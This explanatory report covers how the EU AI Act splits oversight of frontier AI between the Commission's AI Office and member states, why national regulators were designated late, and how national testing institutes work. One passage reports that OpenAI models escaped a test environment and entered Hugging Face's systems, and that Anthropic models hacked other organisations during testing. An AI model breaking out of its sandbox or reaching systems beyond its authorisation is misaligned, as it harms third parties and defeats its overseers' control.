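# How EU Member States Govern AI Risk, and How Researchers Engage Their Governments on Frontier AI

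## What national governments decide about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's triage tool may all run on one model, so a fault or dangerous ability in that model can affect many products at once.

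The EU's main AI law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties for model developers concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission counts among these harms chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as the news agency AP reported on 31 July 2026. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators authorised and they cannot readily stop it. A model enters the systemic-risk class when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have reached that level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

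Two of these harms had just occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic then said that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to AP.

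Most member states have no company that builds frontier models, but their governments still have decisions to make. A hospital in Riga runs much the same software as a hospital in Boston, and an attacker can reach both. Similarly, the AI Act binds any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission holds the direct powers over model developers, but national governments ("capitals", in Brussels shorthand), acting alone or voting together, remain responsible for much of the response to what the models can do.

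### How the AI Act divides the work

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, so no national regulator can fine OpenAI or Mistral for breaking the Act's rules on these models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out the supervision. Lawmakers left Article 88 unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus.

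The AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, Commission officials may request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and few governments have claimed as much power over frontier AI.

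The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it expects to intensify, and that it will keep its formal powers in reserve for when dialogue falls short. Staffing also limits how often it can use those powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

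The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP presented these as an expansion already under way, while Soares reported that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific about procedure and fits the Digital Omnibus, whose new Article 64(3) provides for adequate AI Office resources only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". National governments, through the Council of the EU, adopt the EU budget jointly with the European Parliament, so they help decide how many people supervise frontier models, although they have no say in individual cases.

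Member states do most of the enforcement for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models or by other means. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, each member state must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems on the market and can order corrections or fines. One market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Governments must give these bodies independence, money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and must reassess those needs every year. By March 2026, the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states, by Marcelin's count.

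Article 74 gives inspectors their powers. It extends the EU's general regulation on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems, as the opening of Springlex's *Article 74 Market surveillance and control of AI systems* shows. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 74. The heaviest obligations apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are covered by Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. Others fall under Annex I because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Marcelin cites researchers who still see the Act as mainly decentralised and therefore expect uneven enforcement.

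#### Where the two levels meet

A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is both a system and a model, and Article 75, as rewritten by the Digital Omnibus, determines who supervises it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, in the same consolidated edition, the AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. It has the same competence over AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. This arrangement began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

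Even where one company built both the model and the system, the same-provider rule leaves some fields to national authorities:

- products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I;
- critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions provide, within the limits of Article 74(6);
- the administration of justice.

National authorities also supervise deployers, the organisations that use a system, unless the deployer belongs to the provider's own group. So the Danish authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a Danish firm builds on an American model, while the EU supervises the American company's own chatbot.

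A national authority that has no power over a company can still ask the AI Office to act. If it has good reason to suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it may send a reasoned request through its single point of contact, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks access to information about the underlying model, it may ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. More generally, Article 88(2) lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models where the authority's own tasks require it. A company that builds on a model can also complain about the model's developer through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers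 using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The AI Office in turn relies on national governments. Under the new Articles 75 and 75a, it must notify a country's national authority before restricting a system on that country's market or inspecting premises there. If a company obstructs the inspection, national officials must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

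#### Incident reports

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the state where the incident occurred. They generally have up to 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

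The Digital Omnibus left Article 73 unchanged but created an exception in Article 75(1a). Where the AI Office supervises the high-risk system, the provider reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, even if the harm occurred in another state. If a system from an American developer with its European seat in Dublin caused an accident in Slovenia, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. Paragraph 1a does not require it to inform the Slovenian authority, though that authority may well learn of the accident in other ways.

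The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (as reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Under this definition, a worrying result in a laboratory test is not a serious incident, so a government that relies on incident reports alone will tend to learn about a dangerous capability after someone has used it.

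### The dates that now apply

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. EU legislators wrote in the recitals that the delay was partly due to late technical standards and partly because member states were late in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

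| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against those developers; the AI Office's exclusive competence under Article 75 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
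| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the 2027 deadline for older models. The postponement also affects incident reports, because the test for what counts as high-risk now starts in December 2027 and the reporting duty in Article 73 will apply to few systems before then. Model developers' duties under Article 55 already apply.

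### What stays with the capitals

National security is the largest area reserved to national governments. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the Act does not affect national competences in this field or apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows no change to that paragraph. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a system used by both police and intelligence services probably remains under the Act for its police use. The exemption also covers AI systems without mentioning general-purpose models, so a developer does not obviously escape its duties because a defence ministry is among its customers. Within the exemption, each government decides which models its intelligence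 services test, buy or forbid, and whom they tell about the results.

Each government also has one representative on the AI Board. The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, attend as observers. According to Marcelin, the Board helps national authorities cooperate, shares expertise and offers guidance on how to apply the Act. It cannot fine a company or order the AI Office to open a case. But its members discuss the staffing reports that governments must file every two years, and under Article 66 they can give their views on alerts that the Scientific Panel, the Commission's group of independent experts, issues about general-purpose models. A government worried about a particular model can raise the concern there with all the people who would have to act on it.

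#### Votes in the Council

Changes to the AI Act need a vote in the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments adopt laws jointly with the European Parliament. The Act and the Digital Omnibus both rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so the Council decides by qualified majority. A proposal passes when it meets two conditions together:

- at least 55% of member states vote for it, which means 15 of 27;
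- those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population.

Opponents can block a proposal in two ways. Any 13 states can do so, because the remaining 14 fall short of the required 55% of states. Four or more states can also form a blocking minority if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have close to half the population but still need a fourth state. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Malta counts as one of the 27 states but has only about 0.1% of the population, so small governments tend to look for allies first.

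Officials have usually settled most of a law's text by the time ministers vote. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and 21 governments sent comments and drafting suggestions on the second compromise draft, which were due by 26 February 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026). One government warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation is dated 8 July. Anyone who wanted a ministry to propose an amendment probably had to approach it before the February deadline.

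The Council has less control over delegated acts, the technical rules that the Act lets the Commission adopt. Some of these directly affect frontier AI. Article 51(3), for example, lets the Commission change the thresholds that decide which models count as carrying systemic risk. A change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so governments that form a blocking minority can stop a new law but not a change to these thresholds.

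#### Budgets, cyber agencies and diplomacy

Article 70 requires governments to fund their regulators adequately but does not specify an amount. Governments also decide whether to fund an AI security institute, a state body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. They can also lend staff to the AI Office. Under Article 75a(7), the Office may appoint experts and investigators from a national authority, if that authority agrees, to help supervise the systems in the Office's remit. The Office is small enough that even a few such people could make a visible difference.

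Cyber agencies work largely under other laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive on network security requires each state to maintain incident response teams and to choose one to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. Important companies and public bodies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These agencies know which ministries and utilities run which software, something the AI Office has no particular reason to know.

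National governments can conduct diplomacy on AI without the EU's permission. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway, which is not an EU member, launched the Call for Control, a statement on frontier AI. On 9 November 2026, France convened a meeting where governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Each government chose whether to sign, and neither text changes the AI Act.

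### An example: a model that finds software flaws at scale

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose model that can find exploitable flaws in common software faster than engineers can fix them, and sells access to the model in the EU.

The AI Office has to judge whether the developer assessed cyber offence as a systemic risk before release, and whether its safeguards stop an ordinary customer from using the model to attack a water company. Officials can ask for the test results, request access to run their own evaluation and require stronger safeguards. Their authority is less certain if the developer has not yet released the model. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission expects developers to notify it once they know that they are building one of the most advanced models. The AI Office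 might therefore know that such a model exists and still face a dispute over how far its powers reach.

A national market surveillance authority deals with particular products. If a Polish firm built the model into a safety component for electricity networks, the Polish authority would check whether the product met the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements, because critical infrastructure is a national matter. It could use the 30-day procedure to get information about the underlying model. It could do all this in full only from 2 December 2027, when those requirements begin to apply. If the authority instead suspected a problem with the developer's own coding assistant, it would have to refer the matter to the AI Office, which may take four months to say whether it will open a case.

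The cyber agency cannot wait that long. As it would if a human had found the flaws, it has to find out which hospitals and ministries run the affected software and whether anyone has already broken in, and decide who should learn of each flaw before it becomes public and which repair comes first. For this it needs a list of the flaws, which only the developer may have. The division of powers described above does not guarantee that the AI Office will pass on such a list, so a prior agreement with the developer may be more useful to the agency than any article of the Act.

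The cabinet decides the questions that the other bodies cannot settle. It must decide whether the intelligence services may use the model, and whether they must report the flaws they find or may keep some for their own operations. It must find money if utilities cannot afford emergency repairs. If the developer gives early access to American agencies and banks but to nobody in Europe, the prime minister or foreign minister has to ask for access, alone or with other governments. If ministers conclude that the Act should cover models before release, they need the Commission to propose the change, the European Parliament to agree, and at least 14 other governments to support it. Together with their own, those governments must represent a large enough share of the EU's population.

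## Finding out who oversees AI in a member state

A researcher needs to know which office is a country's national authority to use any of the procedures described above. In November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline for choosing an authority, six governments had not chosen one and another ten had made choices that still needed formal approval. The public lists also contradict one another about several countries, so it helps to know what each list counts.

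### What each government owed by 2 August 2025

Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to all 27 governments on 25 June 2025 to remind them of the deadline. His department sent the letter to their permanent representations, the diplomatic missions that negotiate for them in Brussels. In that letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Viola asked each government for four things by 2 August:

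- the names of its market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, with the remit of each;
- the authority that would act as single point of contact;
- a report on these bodies' money and staff, with an assessment of whether they were adequate;
- the national rules on penalties.

By the same date, governments had to tell the public how to contact these bodies electronically (Article 70, *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, ai-act-law.eu).

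An annex to the letter gives more detail. By default under the AI Act, the body that already supervises a regulated product, such as a medical device, also supervises the AI in it, and financial supervisors do the same for banks. A government that departed from these defaults had to justify its choice and explain how the bodies would coordinate. For certain sensitive systems, such as those that police and border authorities use, it had to show that the supervisor was the data protection authority or met the same legal conditions. It also had to show that a notifying authority had no conflict of interest with the certifiers it approved.

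Viola's officials evidently expected some governments to be late. They asked any government without the national law in place which steps remained, when it expected to adopt the law, and what in the country's politics might change that date. The answers would probably be the best record of why each country fell behind.

The Act also required each member state to list its bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality authorities, by 2 November 2024. *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported six months later that the two countries had still not complied. All 27 member states had done so by June 2026, according to the tracker of national authorities kept by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission's list has 20 bodies each for Germany,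 Belgium and Spain, but only one each for Hungary and Latvia. These bodies may demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III, but those requirements start only in December 2027, so the bodies have little to demand for now.

### How governments have organised supervision

Governments may appoint one regulator or several, as an EU official told Euronews (2025). The table shows what seven governments had chosen by 17 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute last updated its tracker.

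| State | Lead authority or contact point | Notifying authority | Legal status on 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Federal Network Agency | Cabinet bill of 10 February 2026, still before parliament |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, with 15 sectoral authorities | Four bodies, including the same minister | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 |
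| Spain | AI supervisory agency (AESIA), with sectoral authorities | Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence (proposed) | Agency in existence since 2023; draft law for the rest |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Netherlands | State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, with nine other authorities | The same ten authorities | Draft law of April 2026 |
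| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency (Traficom), with sectoral authorities | Four bodies, including Traficom | Law 1377/2025, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI (new) | Minister of Digitalisation | Lower house adopted the law on 11 June 2026; upper house still to vote |

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the same contact points for Ireland, Italy and Spain, though it marks Spain's as awaiting final adoption. Its spring 2026 version had no entry for the other four.

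Germany plans to give most of the work to one existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already oversees telecommunications, energy, post and railways. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's contact point as the sole one for the Commission and for its counterparts in other states. Cyprus has gone further and given its Commissioner of Communications all three roles. Companies and citizens then know whom to contact, and the state can put its few AI specialists in one place. But a telecoms regulator knows little about medical devices or credit scoring and has to get that knowledge from others. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by a law firm, argues that one authority can never do the whole job, because AI is now part of so many products that already have their own regulators. The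 figure in the title is probably meant to provoke, but the argument fits the Act's default rules, so "lead regulator" is a safer description than "the regulator" in most countries.

Communications regulators are a common choice. As of June 2026, nine states had given a communications regulator the lead or contact role in law, or had proposed to: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium's coalition agreement suggests a similar choice. So in about a third of member states, the first official to answer a question about the AI Act is likely to work for a body that deals mostly with telephone and broadband networks.

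Ireland, Finland and the Netherlands instead spread supervision across existing sectoral regulators. A medicines agency that has inspected device makers for years knows the firms and how their products fail, and only needs to add AI to its checks. But every regulator then needs people who understand machine learning, and a small country may not find enough of them for fifteen bodies. A product that crosses sectors may also have several supervisors, and a coordinator can usually describe what the others do but not commit them to anything. To coordinate its regulators, the Irish government planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, which would take over from the minister as contact point. The Dutch draft divides coordination between the digital infrastructure inspectorate and the data protection authority. Latvia, where a ministry report suggests 12 to 14 authorities, would have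 a similar arrangement under its consumer protection centre.

Spain and Poland chose to create a specialised body. Such an agency can hire for the task and has no older duties to distract it, but it needs a founding law, a budget and time to recruit. Spain set up AESIA as an autonomous agency of its digital ministry in September 2023, almost two years before the deadline, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), but its notifying authority still depended on a draft law in June 2026. Clyde & Co reported in May 2025 that the Polish government planned to have its law adopted in the second quarter of that year. The lower house voted for it about a year later than planned.

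A data protection authority is legally independent and has experience investigating large technology companies. Luxembourg's bill would make its National Commission for Data Protection both the lead authority and the contact point. But these authorities are often already short of money. They also specialise in personal data, and an AI system can injure people without processing any, as a faulty lift controller might.

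Italy is the only member state to have put a cybersecurity agency in charge. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to the concerns of people who work on frontier AI, because the agency employs technical staff and is used to handling confidential information about software flaws. The agency is less obviously suited to handling complaints about biased recruitment tools. Security agencies also tend to work closely with the government, while the Act requires supervisors to be independent and impartial.

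The same question arises where a minister holds the role, as in Hungary, which gave it to its Minister for Enterprise Development by decree. The consumer organisation BEUC had pressed the Commission for independent supervisors in June 2024, in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024). Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 digital rights groups had objected in September 2025 to a Hungarian law that allowed facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts consider illegal under the Act. With a minister as supervisor, one part of the government may have to decide whether another part is breaking the law.

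There is no enforcement record yet to show which design works best. All nine states that the Future of Life Institute considered finished in June 2026 had relied on existing bodies. This approach did not guarantee speed, since Germany and the Netherlands were also using existing bodies and were still waiting for their parliaments.

### The record of delay

In May 2025 an official told Euronews that about 95% of member states had chosen a structure and begun to appoint their authorities. The official added that parliaments might cause delays and that countries with recent elections, such as Germany, would probably be late. The 95% estimate turned out to be a poor predictor of what followed.

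Three weeks after the deadline, the Commission had not published its promised list of authorities, according to ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025). ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that the list was out by 3 September 2025 and included seven countries. Marcelin counted only one more in March 2026. That spring, the list marked the decisions on three of its eight contact points (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting final adoption.

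The Future of Life Institute, using a different measure, found on 17 June 2026 that nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had none of these.

The most recent count dates from 9 November 2026. *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on reporting by Politico, reports that sixteen states had not met their obligation. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority, and ten others, which the article does not name, had only a provisional decision. The Commission confirmed these figures, so they carry more weight than an outside tracker's.

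Sixteen governments had still not finished, but more than sixteen missed the August 2025 deadline. Italy's law came into force two months late, Slovenia's three months late and Finland's five. Writing that "sixteen states missed the deadline" therefore understates how many were late in August 2025, and may overstate how many are still unfinished at the time of publication.

The June and November counts each list six states without an authority, but not the same six. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia appear in both. Estonia and Greece appear only in June, and Hungary and Slovakia only in November. In June, Slovakia already had draft legislation naming a new Office for Digital Integrity, so the Commission apparently did not count the draft even as a provisional choice.

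#### Why so many were late

Elections account for part of the delay. Germany held one in early 2025, and a Danish bill lapsed because of the March 2026 election. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, Germany's federal government also had to consult the states and industry associations on a draft dated 11 September 2025, more than a month after the deadline.

The EU contributed to the delays too. In their open letter, the 31 digital rights groups argued that the Commission's lack of response had encouraged national governments to hesitate. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, later said that her country was late partly because the EU had been rewriting its AI laws (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). This explanation suits her government, but it is plausible, since the prospect of a postponement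 gave governments a reason to wait.

Pakosta would prefer a single supervisor at EU level, and said that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading efforts on the issue. She put off the national decisions until the start of the next parliament's term. So a government can be late with its regulator and still take an active interest in AI policy.

If a government fails to designate an authority, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may end before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has criticised Estonia's delay and asked for quick action. In a letter obtained by Politico, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called on the Commission to start formal proceedings against the governments that had not complied, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. He said governments should stop blaming the EU for falling behind on AI when they miss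 their own deadlines.

### Why the lists disagree

A body usually becomes a regulator in three stages. The government first names it in a bill or an announcement. Parliament then gives it the role in law, or ministers do so by decree where they have the power. Finally, the government notifies the Commission, which considers the notification before publishing the contact point. Lists of regulators differ in which stage a body must reach to be counted.

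Some surveys show which stage of designation each country has reached. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*, a tool of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, separates officially designated authorities from those named only in a draft or another formal communication, and from countries that have made no official choice. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* also covers announced, proposed and designated authorities. A reader who takes only the total from such a survey may count authorities whose designation is still only proposed in a bill.

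Even careful lists differ. The Commission had eight countries on its list in spring 2026 and the Future of Life Institute rated nine as clear in June, but only five are in both groups: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The Commission also listed Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, whose arrangements the institute considered incomplete. The institute counted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta as clear, while the Commission had left all four blank. The two or three months between the lists cannot explain the difference, because the Danish, Finnish and Hungarian measures all date from 2025.

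Hungary's 2025 decree named a market surveillance authority, a contact point and a notifying authority, yet a year later the Commission counted Hungary among the six states with none. Perhaps Hungary never completed its notification, or perhaps the Commission did not accept the arrangement. The blank entry in spring is consistent with either explanation.

Two accurate reports on who supervises AI in Denmark can appear to contradict each other. The Danish parliament legislated early, and Law No. 467 came into force on the day of the deadline. It names the Agency for Digital Government as notifying authority, coordinating market surveillance authority and single point of contact, with the data protection authority and the court administration as further supervisors. Yet on 6 August 2026 the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)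 that Denmark had not yet appointed supervisors. According to B.T., the ministry responsible for digital affairs said in writing that this work was still under way. The previous government's bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

Most likely the 2025 law covers only the parts of the AI Act that applied then, chiefly the bans on certain practices, and the lapsed bill was meant to cover the rest. The B.T. article fits this reading because it concerns the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. A researcher can settle the point by checking Law No. 467 to see which articles of the AI Act it mentions. Whether Denmark has a regulator depends on which rules are meant.

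### How to look up a country

The most reliable order is to start with the Commission's list, then read the national law, then the regulator's description of its mandate, and finally its staff and budget figures, because each source can be used to correct the one before.

**The Commission's list** gives the single point of contact, and an asterisk means the national decision is not final. A country with a blank entry may still have an authority, as Finland does. The Commission updates the page continuously, so researchers should note the date of each visit.

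**The national law** shows whether the role has a legal basis. The Future of Life Institute's tracker often gives the number or title of the law or bill, which a researcher can find in the official gazette or on the parliament's website. The main things to check are whether the law is in force, which articles of the AI Act it covers, and whether it includes penalties. Without national penalty rules, a regulator may be able to investigate a company but have trouble fining it. For a bill, the stage it has reached matters more than the government's forecast. Germany's bill had cabinet approval in February 2026 but still had to go through the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states.

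**The regulator's mandate** is usually on its website. An older version of Bundesnetzagentur's *Single point of contact* lists the tasks the contact point will have "unless decided otherwise by the new federal government or by the legislature". This caveat shows that the agency was preparing for a role it did not yet hold. It also matters whether the body supervises companies itself or only coordinates others, because a coordinator may rarely inspect companies. Full market surveillance authorities can inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission.

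**Staff and budget** are the hardest facts to establish and the best guide to what a regulator can do. An agency's total headcount is misleading, because a body with thousands of employees may have only four working on AI. Better sources are budget lines for AI Act work, job advertisements, annual reports and answers to parliamentary questions. The resource reports that governments were due to send the Commission in August 2025 should also contain the figures, and the next round is due in August 2027. EU citizens and residents can request the reports under the EU's access-to-documents rules, though the Commission can refuse some requests.

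Regulators will probably have few AI specialists. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, at a conference in 2025. According to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*, he said that countries already struggle to fund their data protection agencies and lose AI specialists to companies that pay far more. He said regulators need "some real experts" to understand what companies tell them. Zenner was speaking about the EU as a whole, and a particular regulator may be better off.

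#### When the Commission's list is blank

In a country without a designated authority, a ministry normally coordinates the work. For some of these countries, the Future of Life Institute lists the body that attended the AI Board meeting on 10 September 2024. Bulgaria sent its Ministry of Electronic Governance, Croatia its Central State Office for the Development of Digital Society, and Greece its Ministry of Digital Governance.

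Such information goes out of date quickly. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications represented Estonia at that meeting, but by June 2025 Viola's letter had gone to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, where a unit for AI and data handled it. Estonia's public document register shows this because it lists the official and unit responsible for each incoming letter. Where a country keeps such a register, searching it for "AI Act" can identify the right unit faster than checking an organisation chart.

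Belgium and Austria have no AI regulator yet, but each has a likely candidate. Belgium's coalition agreement points to the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator runs an AI Service Desk, which a 2023 government plan described as a future market surveillance authority. Both can be worth talking to before any law passes, though their staff don't yet have the power to enforce AI rules.

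### What a missing authority does and does not stop

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so its duties bind companies directly even if the national government has done nothing. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the newer ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images, people can complain to the authorities or enforce the rules directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office also takes complaints about the systems within its remit, so a user in Sofia or Zagreb can complain to it about an American developer's chatbot.

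For most other systems, a country without an authority has nobody to receive a complaint, investigate it or impose a fine. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. People can sue in principle, but few will pay to do so over a fake video. Companies also lack guidance. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that firms cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and expect an authority to guide them.

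Some effects of not designating authorities reach beyond the country's borders. A country without a single point of contact has no obvious way to send the AI Office a reasoned request about a company. Without a notifying authority, a country cannot approve local organisations to certify high-risk products. Its manufacturers can use certifiers in other member states, but queues will be longer if many countries are in the same position. Authorities elsewhere can act on products in their own markets and must inform the Commission and the other member states, but it is unclear who would follow up in a country with no designated body.

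Because the high-risk rules were postponed, a missing authority mainly affects the bans and the transparency rules until December 2027. After that it would also affect recruitment software, credit scoring, police systems and most incident reports. Legal 500 notes that EU lawmakers set fixed dates this time instead of tying them to the completion of technical standards, so governments still without a regulator should not count on another extension.

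### Why an AI Act regulator may have no remit for frontier models

Even a well-staffed national regulator may be the wrong place to raise concerns about frontier AI. The Commission is responsible for the models themselves, so the regulator's ordinary work does not include assessing whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or could evade its operators' control, unless the model is part of a system the regulator oversees. Its staff and budget will mostly be devoted to preparing for high-risk products.

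Staff at the single point of contact pass on information and may have no say in the national position on frontier AI. They may not sit on the AI Board either. In the three countries above with a blank entry, a ministry or state office took the seat.

Some regulators do have a relevant remit, but under other laws. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency was responsible for protecting Italian networks before it received any role under the AI Act, and Finland's Traficom includes the national cyber security centre. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity, and testing frontier models is another separate matter. A briefing on AI models that find software flaws would reach an organisation with cyber specialists if it were sent to the AI Act contact point in Italy or Finland, but Germany's contact point, the Federal Network Agency, would probably have to forward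 it.

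## National institutes that test frontier models

Regulators mostly deal with a frontier model after it goes on sale. An AI security institute tries to find out earlier what the model can do, so ministers have time to prepare. Until August 2026, France was apparently the only EU member state with such an institute. Most European governments still depend on what institutes abroad choose to tell them.

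### What an institute does that a regulator does not

Other governments usually take the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, as their model. According to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, the institute has more than 250 staff, a yearly budget equivalent to over €76 million and preferential access to state computing power. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Bitkom likens it to a start-up inside government. In its first eleven weeks, it hired top researchers and experts from leading AI companies, and the then prime minister personally helped recruit them.

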